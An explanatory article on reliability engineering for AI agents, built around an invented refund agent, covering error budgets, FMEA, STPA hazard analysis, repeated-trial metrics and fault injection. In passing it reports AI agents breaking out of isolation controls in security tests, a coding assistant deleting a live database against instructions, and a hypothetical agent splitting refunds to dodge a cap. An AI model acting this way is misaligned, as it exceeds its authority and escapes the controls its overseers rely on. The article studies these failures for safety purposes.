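# Reliability engineering for AI systems at scale: limiting damage, reproducing decisions and stopping safely

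## What reliability means for a system that makes decisions

Reliability engineering is the discipline of making systems do a specified job for a stated time under stated conditions, and measuring how often they fail. It began with physical equipment, and over the past two decades engineers at Google and elsewhere have adapted it to large online services. AI systems pose a new problem for it because many of them work as agents, meaning that an AI model takes actions through software tools, in a loop, towards a goal. Users of a broken website usually see an error page, but an agent can fail by making a bad decision while every page loads normally.

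In an invented example, an online shop's AI agent reads each refund request, looks up the order, and pays or refuses. It issues 1,000 refunds an hour, averaging $40 each and capped at $200. Of these, 3% go to customers whom the shop's policy excludes, perhaps because they bought the goods too long ago. The shop loses $1,200 an hour on those 30 refunds, but its monitoring dashboard shows no problem, because it records only whether the service is up and how fast it responds, and the agent answers within seconds, day and night. Digital Today, a South Korean news outlet, reported a similar real case, described by Suja Viswesan, an IBM vice president for software cybersecurity, in which a customer-service agent approved refunds against policy.

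### The parts of a deployed AI system

A language model is a trained neural network that receives text and produces text. By itself it cannot look up an order or move money, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, performs such actions and carries information between calls. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness runs in a loop. On each turn, it assembles the model's input, calls the model, carries out the action specified in the output, and adds the result to the next input.

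Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, divide the harness into eight functions, including tools, memory and permissions. They leave out the model itself, the internal state of the servers that run it, and the outside systems on which the agent acts. For someone tracing a fault in the refund agent, it helps to list some of those functions separately, alongside the model and the hardware:

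| Part | In the refund agent | A possible fault |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the request and the order, and proposes a payment or a refusal | Accepts an excuse that the policy rules out |
| Harness | Builds the model's input, runs its tool calls, retries after errors | Repeats a payment after a timeout |
| Tools | Order lookup and payment service | The lookup returns the delivery date in place of the purchase date |
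| Permissions | Payments up to $200 need no human approval | Nothing limits the number of payments to one customer |
| Stored memory | Notes on customers and earlier cases | A note about one exceptional refund becomes a general practice |
| Serving hardware | The processors that run the model, often another company's | The processors slow down or stop |

An availability dashboard reliably shows only the hardware fault.

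The row on permissions doesn't show the practical difference between instructing the model and enforcing a rule in software. The shop may have written "refuse claims after 30 days" into the model's standing instructions. Gertler and colleagues classify such guidance as input that may influence the model's output but doesn't guarantee compliance. With a permission rule, software in the harness compares the purchase date with today's date and blocks the payment if more than 30 days have passed, whatever the model has produced.

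The harness affects both an agent's performance and its safety. In one controlled comparison cited by Gertler and colleagues, a package of harness changes raised the number of programming tasks the same model solved completely from 43 to 72 out of 169. After OpenAI's models broke through isolation controls during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, the company reported from preliminary experiments that their measured tendency to attack systems outside a test's scope can fall more than a hundredfold under the harness and instructions of its products. That is a developer's result on a single evaluation, and nobody should expect the same reduction elsewhere. Both results support Liu's position in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) that testing the model alone is not enough to assess a deployed agent.

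### Service level objectives and error budgets

Site reliability engineering (SRE) is the practice, developed at Google, of using engineering methods to run large online services. Its main tool is the service level objective (SLO), which Google's *Service Level Objectives* defines as a target value or range for some measured property of the service. With a target of 99.9% availability, the service may be down 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes in 30 days. Engineers call this allowance the error budget.

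Ben Treynor Sloss, who founded SRE at Google, held that 100% is the wrong reliability target for pretty much everything. In Datadog's talk *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*, Google staff explain that this is because costs climb steeply as a service approaches 100%, while users gain less and less from each step. A team can release changes quickly while its failures stay within the amount its target allows, called the error budget, but should slow down once that budget is used up.

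This method can be applied to more than uptime. O'Reilly's *The Reliability Stack* counts quality and dependability as parts of reliability alongside availability, so the shop could set a target that 99.9% of its refunds comply with policy. The agent issues 720,000 refunds in 30 days, which gives an error budget of 720 wrong refunds, or $28,800 at the average amount. At an error rate of 3%, the agent would use up that budget in one day. An SLO on policy compliance would therefore have exposed the fault almost at once, provided that someone could tell which refunds were wrong.

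Even then, a count treats all failures alike. The same 720 refunds at the cap of $200 would cost $144,000, and a message that disclosed another customer's address would use up no more of the budget than a mistaken $5 payment. Tim Falzone and Sloss himself addressed this weakness in a December 2024 article for USENIX, the computing systems association, arguing that error budgets suited products that were largely "stateless web services". A stateless service keeps nothing between requests, so a user whose search fails loses a few seconds and tries again. Fixing a service quickly does not undo a privacy breach, data loss or a regulatory violation, so Falzone and Sloss want "error budgets of zero" for these failures.

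A 2021 outage at Google illustrates the limits of the older approach. A program automatically reduced the computing quotas of services that seemed to use less than their share. It received a wrong figure for one critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service needed. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could step in, but the system alerted no one to the pending cut, which eventually took effect. The program had done what its designers intended with the input it received, so a stricter SLO on it would not have helped.

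A budget of zero cannot be an ordinary measured target, because no finite record of good behaviour proves that a loss will never occur. Applied to every loss, it would also forbid the shop to pay any refunds. It makes more sense as a design rule for a short list of losses. The shop tolerates some mistaken $40 payments, but builds the system so that no sequence of model outputs can empty its bank account.

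### Reliability, safety and capability

Safety engineers commonly use the definitions in *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012). Reliability is the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, while safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A system can be reliable but unsafe, as in Leveson's example of a chemical plant that very reliably makes chemicals while releasing toxic material into its surroundings. Conversely, an operator who breaks the prescribed procedure to avert an accident is unreliable but safe.

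A system can fail even when all its components work. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes how this happened to NASA's Mars Polar Lander. The lander's legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded during descent. The software engineers had understood such signals to mean that the lander had touched down, so the software shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both worked, but the designers had missed the interaction between them.

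An AI system's capability usually means its average success on a set of tasks, which is what most benchmarks report. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that reliability is a separate property, so a highly capable system can be unreliable and a weaker one can be highly reliable within its limits. An agent that always fails on the same 3% of cases has the same average as one that fails on a random 3%. The difference matters a great deal to the shop, which can send a known class of difficult claims to human staff but has no way to set aside failures that could fall anywhere. The incidents the paper cites include one in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it.

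One study measured 15 models on two benchmarks and found only small improvements in reliability over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose faster. The result depends on how the study combined its measures, and newer models may have narrowed the gap. The distinction between reliability and accuracy does not depend on this trend.

The refund agent could have any of these properties and lack another. If the written policy doesn't limit refunds per customer, an agent that follows it flawlessly is reliable, but a group of fraudsters can use the agent to drain the shop's funds. If an agent passes every claim to a human whenever the order database is slow, it loses no money, but on a busy day it decides few claims itself.

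### What a reliability claim has to contain

If reliability is always relative to requirements and conditions, "the agent is 99.9% reliable" means very little on its own. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, hold that a reliability claim is valid only if it comes with a failure definition, an operating envelope and evidence. The failure definition lists the outcomes and conduct that count as failures, including unauthorised actions. The envelope describes the intended users, the range of inputs, the tools, and the changes and attacks the operator expects. The evidence combines tests before release with monitoring and incident analysis afterwards.

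A usable claim for the shop might be that fewer than one refund in 1,000 over 30 days broke the written policy, reached the wrong person or went out twice. The claim would cover domestic orders of up to $200, handled with named versions of the model, the instructions and the payment tool, and would rest on a human audit of a random sample. Someone could check a claim this specific, but Pan and colleagues warn that evidence from one configuration may no longer hold after a change to the prompt, the model or a tool. Each such change therefore calls for new tests of whatever it affects.

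Their broad definition of failure includes privacy breaches and unsafe tool use, and they count it as a success when an agent recognises a gap in its reasoning and asks a human. In Leveson's terms, this writes safety constraints into the specification, where engineers can test them. This seems sensible, but it covers only the losses that somebody thought to write down, and those don't include losses from the missing limit on refunds per customer. Falzone and Sloss describe the same problem at Google, where reliability engineers had long aimed to make systems behave as designed and now have to ask whether the design is correct. To answer that, they need to analyse hazards, which are states of a whole system that lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough.

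Pan and colleagues apply a stricter standard to systems that generate reasoning as text, counting a correct answer as a failure if it follows an invalid argument. A practical reason for this is that an agent that pays a valid refund for an invented reason may pay an invalid one next time. But they acknowledge that the written reasoning may be a justification produced after the fact. An auditor who reads it therefore cannot be sure that it shows how the agent reached its decision.

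### What changes when the system is an AI model

Most of what precedes would apply to any automated decision-maker, including Google's quota program. Machine learning adds two difficulties, which Murphy and Underwood identify in *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, a 2025 article in ACM Queue, from long experience of running AI systems. AI models lack the determinism that conventional software at least ostensibly has, and data drives an AI system's behaviour as much as code does.

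The first difference makes health checks less reliable. To test a conventional service, an engineer sends a fixed request and compares the response with the expected one. Murphy and Underwood imagine asking a model how many legs humans have. The stored answer is "Two", but a newer model replies that most people have two and some have one or none. The check flags this reply even though it is correct. The opposite error is worse for the shop. The agent can handle the test claim properly and then pay an invalid one a minute later. This may happen even when the input is identical, because the way servers process requests can alter a model's output.

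Because the system depends on data, its behaviour can change even when nobody at the shop has changed anything. Customers may start using new wording, or a holiday season may bring a kind of claim that was rare in the training data. The supplier may also replace the model or alter its hidden instructions. Murphy and Underwood observe that the "GPT-4o" answering at 16:18 is not guaranteed to be the same system as the "GPT-4o" answering at 18:16.

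AI systems also take longer to repair. Engineers can correct a conventional program and release the new version quickly, but a new model can take months and cost millions of dollars. Even a change to the instructions may need days or weeks of systematic testing. If the agent keeps running during a week of testing, at a cost of $1,200 an hour, the shop loses about $200,000.

Many operators would not know if their system had a problem. Murphy and Underwood cite a 2024 survey in which half of the responding practitioners did not monitor their models' performance in production. They suggest this is because an alert needs a metric with a stable threshold, and the quality of free text rarely provides one. The survey predates much of the current use of agents, and monitoring may have become more common since, but that difficulty remains. Agents are easier to monitor than chatbots in one respect.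 A refund's amount, recipient and purchase date are ordinary fields that software can check against the policy before any money moves, although no field records whether the customer's lamp really arrived broken.

Site reliability engineering (SRE) has well-tested practices for limiting the damage from failures. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* (Walcer, Guliani and colleagues) recommends releasing every change gradually, citing a configuration change that disabled YouTube for 13 minutes. It also recommends a "Big Red Button" that reverses the change that caused a failure, and reduced modes of operation for when a system cannot run normally. These practices work best where engineers can restore an earlier state, but if a system has sent a refund to a thief who has already withdrawn it, restoring the earlier software does not recover the money.

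Anyone who runs such an agent therefore needs to know how far the damage can spread before something contains it. They also need to know whether, when a customer or an auditor disputes a payment months later, the shop can reconstruct what information the agent had and why it paid. Finally, they need to know whether someone can halt the agent at its busiest hour, with some payments half complete and customers waiting, without causing new harm.

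## Finding the ways an AI system can cause harm

The shop's policy has no limit on refunds per customer, and an agent that follows the policy perfectly will never reveal that gap. Engineers look for such gaps with hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could cause a loss, preferably before building it. They can use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to start with the system's parts and trace the damage their failures could cause, or systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to start with the losses and work back to the decisions that could cause them.

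### Failure mode and effects analysis

FMEA began with the US military in the 1940s, according to IEEE's *Failure Mode And Effect Analysis (FMEA)*. The analyst lists each component, the ways it can fail, how each failure would affect the whole system, and how anyone would notice it. The international standard, IEC (2018), applies the method to software, human action and interfaces as well as hardware.

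To decide what to fix first, the analyst usually rates each failure for likelihood, severity and difficulty of detection, often from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three ratings into a risk priority number. Suppose the shop rates a repeated payment at 6, 2 and 4, which gives 48. A message that discloses another customer's address might get 2, 8 and 3, which also gives 48, even though the shop can absorb the loss from the repeated payment but cannot undo the disclosure. NASA's draft *Standard for Performing a Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* deals with this by adding severity categories and requiring corrective action for any failure in the most severe ones, whatever its risk priority number.

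FMEA would work well for the shop on faults such as an order lookup that returns the wrong date. But the NASA draft also assumes that all inputs are within specification and that failures happen one at a time. Customers can write anything to a refund agent, so its inputs have no real specification, and the missing limit on refunds is not a failure of any component.

### Google's 2021 quota incident

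The 2021 outage at Google shows what a list of component failures can miss. Because of a wrong usage figure, a program called the quota rightsizer cut a critical service's resources after a delay of several weeks, during which nobody learned of the pending cut. The usage figures came from several data collectors and were combined by complicated logic. Engineers had worked hard on the rightsizer's own calculation but understood much less about the figures it received.

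Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, describes what appears to be the same incident, with a 30-day delay. In that account, indicators of the coming cut existed, but no engineer was monitoring them.

An ordinary review would look for the root cause in a chain of failures. Falzone and Sloss object in their USENIX article that the choice of a first link is arbitrary, since it could be the wrong figure, the missing notice or the original decision to automate the cuts. They prefer MIT engineer Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats an accident as a failure of control. A controller needs a goal, a way to act, a model of the thing it controls and a way to observe that thing's state. The rightsizer had a goal and could act on it, but its model of the service was wrong because its observations were wrong.

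On this view, Google's system was in a hazardous state for weeks before anything broke, so engineers would have had plenty of time to act if they had been looking. Most of the improvements they found were to feedback in parts of the system that had seemed unrelated to quotas.

### STPA step by step

STPA is the method for applying this model in advance. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide it into four steps.

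The analyst begins with losses, meaning anything the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable. The shop's might be money, customers' trust and customers' privacy. Next come the hazards, which describe the state of the whole system and not the fault of a part. "The lookup returns the wrong date" is only a cause. The refund service has at least three hazards:

- H1: the shop pays out money without a valid claim.
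- H2: the shop withholds money it owes.
- H3: the shop exposes one customer's data to another.

The analyst inverts a hazard to get a safety constraint, such as "the shop must pay only valid claims". The analyst also writes constraints for when prevention fails, such as "the shop must detect invalid payments and stop further ones".

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram in which commands point down and feedback points up. The shop's staff are at the top, since they set the policy and can pause the agent. Below them is the agent, which can pay a claim, refuse it, pass it to a human, or place a hold on a suspicious account. The payment service and the customer accounts are at the bottom. The diagram already shows a flaw, because the staff are responsible for stopping invalid payments but their only feedback is a dashboard of uptime and response times. Drawing the diagram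 doesn't require assuming that commands are obeyed, which is useful when one of the controllers is a language model.

In the third step, the analyst looks for contexts in which each command would be unsafe. A command can be missing when needed, harmful when given, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stopped too soon or continued too long. The last type applies only to actions with a duration. A refund is over once the agent sends it, so the table uses an account hold for that row.

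| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The agent does not pay when a customer has a valid claim for a broken lamp | H2 | Every valid claim must lead to a payment or reach a human within two days |
| Provided | The agent pays when the customer bought the goods more than 30 days ago | H1 | The agent must not pay claims on purchases older than 30 days |
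| Wrong time or order | The agent pays for a return before the warehouse has inspected it | H1 | Payment for a return must follow inspection |
| Stopped too soon | The agent lifts a hold on a suspicious account before staff finish their review | H1 | A hold must last until staff release it |

Leveson and Thomas call these four types provably complete, meaning that they cover every form an unsafe action can take. An analyst can still miss some of the contexts in which an unsafe action could happen.

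The final step is to work out how each unsafe action could come about. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, a workshop by MIT and Google, give sentence templates for four kinds of scenario. For the unpaid claim on the lamp, they would be:

- **Controller:** the agent has the right information but misreads the policy and refuses.
- **Feedback:** the customer's photograph fails to load, so the agent sees no evidence of damage.
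- **Control path:** the agent orders the payment, but the order never reaches the payment service.
- **Controlled process:** the payment service receives the order but does not pay, because the customer's card has expired.

A better model would probably help only with the misread policy. The other three need changes to ordinary software.

### When every part works as designed

Leveson and Thomas collect accidents in which no component failed. One of these accidents stopped the car ferries in Washington State. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the ferries carried these cars with their engines off, the device disabled them, and they had to wait for tow trucks.

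Something similar could happen at the shop. Suppose its returns system marks a parcel "received" as soon as the courier scans it, so that customers can follow its progress. The agent follows its instructions and pays the refund when it sees that status. The warehouse also follows its procedure, which is to open each parcel three days later and report empty boxes to the stock team. If 2% of refunds are for empty boxes, the agent pays 20 of these claims an hour. By the time the warehouse opens the first empty box, the shop has paid 1,440 of them, or $57,600. The payments then continue because the stock team has no control over the agent.

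An FMEA of the courier scan, the agent and the warehouse might find nothing wrong with any of them. STPA has a good chance of finding the problem, because the analyst has to ask whether the agent could pay too early and what feedback would mislead it, which in this case is "received", because it does not mean "inspected".

### Four levels of failure

Pan and colleagues keep FMEA but widen the range of failures that it covers. They sort the failures of AI systems into four levels:

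| Level | What goes wrong | In the refund service |
|---|---|---|
| Component | A model, data source or tool gives a wrong result | The model invents a policy exception |
| Operating loop | The agent skips a check, relies on stale memory or retries without limit | The agent pays without looking up the order |
| Agent conduct | An action breaks limits on authority, honesty, privacy or oversight | The agent splits a $300 refund in two to stay under the cap |
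| Network and governance | Connections between agents, or the arrangements for overseeing them, cause a failure | One agent's summary of a claim omits the purchase date that a second agent needs |

The most useful distinction for agents is between the loop and conduct. The loop covers whether the agent carried out its checks and stopping rules, and conduct covers whether its actions stayed within its authority. The agent that splits the refund may have run every check correctly and still exceeded its authority. A severe incident can involve all four levels, as when an agent in a cybersecurity test finds a route out of its network, carries on past the intended boundary and alters real systems while oversight is weak.

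A traditional hardware FMEA has no obvious place for an agent that works perfectly but exceeds its authority. The version by Pan and colleagues has a separate row for "unsafe actions", which lists causes such as ambiguous instructions and excessive permissions, warning signs such as attempted deletions, and controls such as an independent check before each action. But analysts still have to think of the failures themselves. The courier's scan would fit under governance, but nothing in the four levels would prompt an analyst to think of it. STPA is more systematic here because the analyst examines every command in turn.

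### How good is the evidence for STPA?

Falzone and Sloss write that analyses taking engineer-weeks each have found hundreds of scenarios in some of Google's most complex systems. Thomas and colleagues describe a case in which 26 engineer-hours of analysis found seven critical flaws in a design that was approved and ready to ship. They believe this prevented an outage for every user in a region. These are Google's own accounts, and they include no controlled comparisons. Other reviewers might have found some of the same flaws, and nobody can confirm that the outage would have happened.

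Leveson and Thomas go further, claiming that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and more, at much lower cost. A small experiment by Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, supports only part of this claim. In it, 21 students analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each of three groups used all three methods: STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. On average, STPA produced 44% of the safety requirements found for a system, FMEA 33% and fault trees 23%. But STPA took longer, at 116 minutes compared with 94 for FMEA and 88 for fault trees.

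Compared with FMEA, the students using STPA found about a third more requirements in about a quarter more time. This modest advantage comes from novices working on physical systems. The experiment also didn't test whether the requirements would have prevented accidents.

Adoption is another problem. Holthaus reports that only about half of those who registered for Google's first three-day workshop attended, and that most people who attended a workshop did not go on to try STPA on their own systems. The amount of work may put people off. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) gives the example of a small system whose 20 control actions can yield 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. At the same ratios, the refund agent's four commands and the staff's two would yield 24 unsafe control actions and 96 loss scenarios.

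Language models can do some of this work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that they were effective at working through the checklist of unsafe actions. But the analysis then depends on another AI system. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools and finds hazards in the tools themselves. For example, a report could be emailed with unresolved validation errors, or a tampered system description could steer the analysis.

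### STPA applied to AI agents

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies an adapted STPA to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change them and send email. In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues, even though no one has attacked the system and every tool has worked correctly.

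The team listed the people affected, what each of them valued, and how they could lose it. From this list they derived requirements, and then rules precise enough for software to enforce, such as a ban on emails containing data that should be kept private from the recipient. They tested the rules in a formal model, a mathematical description that a program can search exhaustively up to a set length. The search quickly found leaks without the rules but none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The result is promising but early, because the team had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a real agent. It also depends on private data being labeled correctly.

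Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a larger system, a coding agent working inside a generic AI company. They set FMEA aside because it deals with individual component failures and is less suited to risks that emerge from interactions. One unsafe control action they found with STPA was a shutdown command issued after the agent had already produced harmful output. The safety team may recognise the danger but be delayed by its own approval procedure, or the warning may be stuck in a queue. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) similarly identifies timing and duration as potentially the hardest problems, because AI systems and their human controllers can work at such different speeds.

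Carlucci and colleagues also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to examine how ordinary variation in people's work can add up. Over several months, staff grant exceptions to permissions, delete monitoring rules that never catch anything, and review more code in the same number of hours. Each decision is reasonable, but together they weaken every safeguard at once. An STPA done at launch could easily miss this drift because it describes the controls as designed.

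The study has limits that its authors acknowledge. They worked from public documents and have not confirmed that these hazards occur at any company. Different analysts would plausibly have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards. They did not rank their findings because they had no data on frequency or severity. The shop would have the same problem, since STPA would give it a long list of ways to lose money but no estimate of how likely each one is.

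### Agents as operators

So far the agent has been part of the system that people keep safe, but some engineers now want agents to do the safety work as well. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), the software engineer Lorin Hochstein responds to Boris Tane's proposal that agents should respond first when a service breaks and call a human only when they are stuck.

Hochstein expects this to work in many cases. Repairing a service means controlling it, and a controller has to be more complex to handle more situations, which is an argument for using agents. But a more complex controller is harder for people to understand, and agents pursue goals in ways that human colleagues would not. Hochstein's example is a 2026 security incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which agents used previously unknown software flaws to get past security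 controls.

Tane assumes that an agent will recognise a problem it can't solve and ask for help. Hochstein fears that it will instead attempt a repair, make things worse and try again. Humans would then arrive late to a fault that was too hard for the agent, along with the effects of its failed repairs. They might also have to struggle against the agent if it is still making changes. This is a prediction, and Hochstein gives no example of it happening.

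It is still specific enough to analyse with STPA. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a rollback, which returns a service to its previous version. This is often the right repair, but it is unsafe if the older version has a security flaw or is no longer compatible with the current database. An agent that monitors only the error rate would have no feedback about either danger. Calling a human is also a control action, and it can come too late. The shop could therefore require any agent that repairs its refund service to alert a person when it begins its first repair, while there is only one fault to understand.

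## Measuring reliability and what tests can prove

Engineers estimate how often the failures listed in a hazard analysis will happen by running the agent many times in tests or counting its failures in use. With either method, a single average success rate leaves out a lot of information. Some failure rates are also too low for any practical test to establish.

### How errors compound

An agent usually has to get many steps right in a row. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, so a failure at one step doesn't change the chance of failure at another. A five-step refund would then succeed about 95% of the time, and a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99^100).

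If step failures are not independent, a 100-step task whose steps each succeed 99% of the time can have any success rate from 0% to 99%. Suppose 1% of customers have corrupt records, and every step fails for them but never for anyone else. The whole task then succeeds 99% of the time. If instead exactly one step fails in every task, with each of the 100 steps equally likely to be the one, each step still succeeds 99% of the time but no task ever does.

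Agents can also recover from failed steps, for instance by repeating a lookup that timed out. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying component reliabilities without evidence that the components fail independently. Independence is especially doubtful when several agents run on the same model. Measuring reliability on complete tasks is safer.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures describe repeated attempts at a task. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. An average success rate doesn't determine either of them, as two imaginary agents show:

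| Agent | Single try | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on half its tasks, and succeeds half the time on the rest | 75% | 99.8% | 50.2% |
| Has a 75% chance on every task | 75% | Over 99.9% | 10.0% |

For the first agent, the reliable half of the tasks contributes 50 percentage points to pass^8. The other half adds almost nothing, because the chance of passing one of those tasks eight times in a row is 1 in 256.

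Pass@k suits a programmer who can test eight candidate programs and keep one that works. The shop pays or refuses a claim based on the agent's first answer, so pass^k is closer to what it needs. A dishonest customer may also be able to resubmit a claim. If the agent wrongly accepts a certain invalid claim 3% of the time, and each attempt is independent, someone who submits it 20 times has a 46% chance of being paid at least once.

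In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) applied both measures to questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that use the same logic. The team ran 18 models six times on every question and computed pass^4 as the share of all possible sets of four runs in which every answer was right. A model that answers a question correctly in five of its six runs scores only 33%, because just 5 of the 15 possible sets exclude the wrong answer.

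The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and 93.8% to 97.5% correctly on all four tries. Their average fell to 86% when they had to answer all four questions in a family correctly on all four tries.

That last test requires 16 correct answers. If each answer had independently had a 97% chance of being correct, which is about the five models' average, they would have passed about 60% of the families. They did better because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs.

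Errors on different questions in the same family, however, were close to independent. For Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, multiplying the pass^4 rates of four questions predicts a family score of 77.4%, compared with a measured score of 80.5%. Success on one version of a question was therefore weak evidence of success on a close variant. The shop should test each kind of claim in several wordings, because repeating one wording would miss many failures.

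Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning barely helped with them. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high lifted its family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. More reasoning may therefore do little to prevent mistakes by an agent that judges photographs of broken lamps.

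The team kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, so the 86% doesn't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. Individual people, working without tools, answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one attempt, but the team did not test them repeatedly, so the benchmark doesn't show that people are more consistent than models.

### A reliability profile for agents

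*Humanity's First Exam* excludes tools to isolate the model. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents that use tools, running 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. One of their two benchmarks, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. The other, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, including refunds. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

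The team ran every task five times. Where a model had a setting for randomness, they turned it to zero, so that any remaining variation came from other causes, such as the way servers process requests. They also ran the tasks with five paraphrases of the instructions, with reformatted data, and with faults injected into 20% of the calls to tools and other services. They divided reliability into four dimensions:

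| Dimension | What it covers | How they measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeatable behaviour | Variation in outcomes, actions and costs over five runs |
| Robustness | Stability when conditions change | Accuracy with faults, reformatted data or paraphrases, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Confidence that matches success | The agent's rating of its own work from 0 to 100, compared with the result |
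| Safety | The frequency and severity of broken rules | A language model's review of each run |

To measure outcome consistency, they calculated (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeeded, and averaged the results over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five give 0.36. The formula comes from dividing the variance of the outcomes, p(1 − p), by its largest possible value, 0.25, and subtracting the result from 1. Of the two imaginary agents with 75% accuracy, the one that always succeeds on half the tasks would score 0.5 and the other 0.25. Five runs give only a rough estimate, however. If an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task, its average score over five runs is 0.2 instead of 0 because of chance alone.

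Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and their costs varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

Most models scored close to the maximum on robustness to tool faults and reformatted data, but paraphrased instructions caused large drops for some of them, mainly on GAIA. The difference may be partly because the fault test was mild. In the team's published procedure, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. Only about 2% of calls would therefore end in a fault that the agent sees, and nine-tenths of those would be obvious errors such as timeouts.

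Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination, and one can improve without the other. Calibration means that an agent claiming 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time, and discrimination means that it is more confident on tasks it gets right than on tasks it gets wrong. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. The shop needs discrimination more. If its agent is right on 97% of refunds and reports 97% confidence in every one, the agent is perfectly calibrated, but staff can't use its confidence to decide which refunds to check.

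Recent models also broke fewer safety rules. The most common violation on τ-bench was getting the amount of a charge or refund wrong.

The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average can hide a rare catastrophe, and they treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint. Their separate safety score can also hide rare catastrophes. It is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations, where the worst severity counts as 1. An agent that did the worst possible harm on 1% of its tasks would score 0.99. Anyone deciding whether to deploy an agent should therefore read the record of severe violations as well as the score.

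The team acknowledge that two benchmarks cover little of what agents do, that they used only one harness for each, and that the language model judging safety can be wrong. Setting randomness to zero may also have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use.

They answer two objections. One is that a separate measure of reliability is redundant because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. They reply that this is true only at perfect accuracy, which models are far from reaching on realistic tasks. For outcome consistency, the objection is stronger than they acknowledge. An agent with 75% accuracy can score anywhere from 0.25 to 1, but one with 99% accuracy must score at least 0.96. The reply works better for the other dimensions, since an agent with 99% accuracy on a benchmark may still fail when tasks are reworded or do great damage in the 1% of cases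 it gets wrong.

The other objection is that reliability in their sense is not always desirable, as with a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time. They accept this and suggest that users drop or reweight the measures that don't suit their purpose. The shop would want consistent refund decisions but might not care what order the agent looks things up in.

### Injecting faults

Tan and colleagues (2026) built a harsher fault test, AgentChaos, which damages the model's responses before they reach the harness. In its 65 configurations, it can return a server error, delay a response, cut it short or garble it. The published results cover five agent systems and four models.

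On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the worst affected system was MapCoder, in which several agents pass work along a fixed sequence. Its single-try success fell by 46 to 49 percentage points on average, whichever model it used. Three other systems, whose agents debate, converse or revise their work, lost 15 to 24 points. Changing the model changed each system's loss by less than 7 points, so system design mattered much more than the model. In the project page's figures, only MapCoder keeps the same rank (last) with every model, which contradicts the page's statement that all four systems do.

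Truncated responses caused the largest losses, partly because they are hard to detect. An agent system can detect a server error and try again, but a response cut off at 30% of its length may look finished and pass to the next agent. Attempts to diagnose truncation from the results were right only 4.3% of the time. *AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar pattern. Its five agent configurations passed about nine in ten tests with faults in running the tools, but only about five in ten with faults in data quality.

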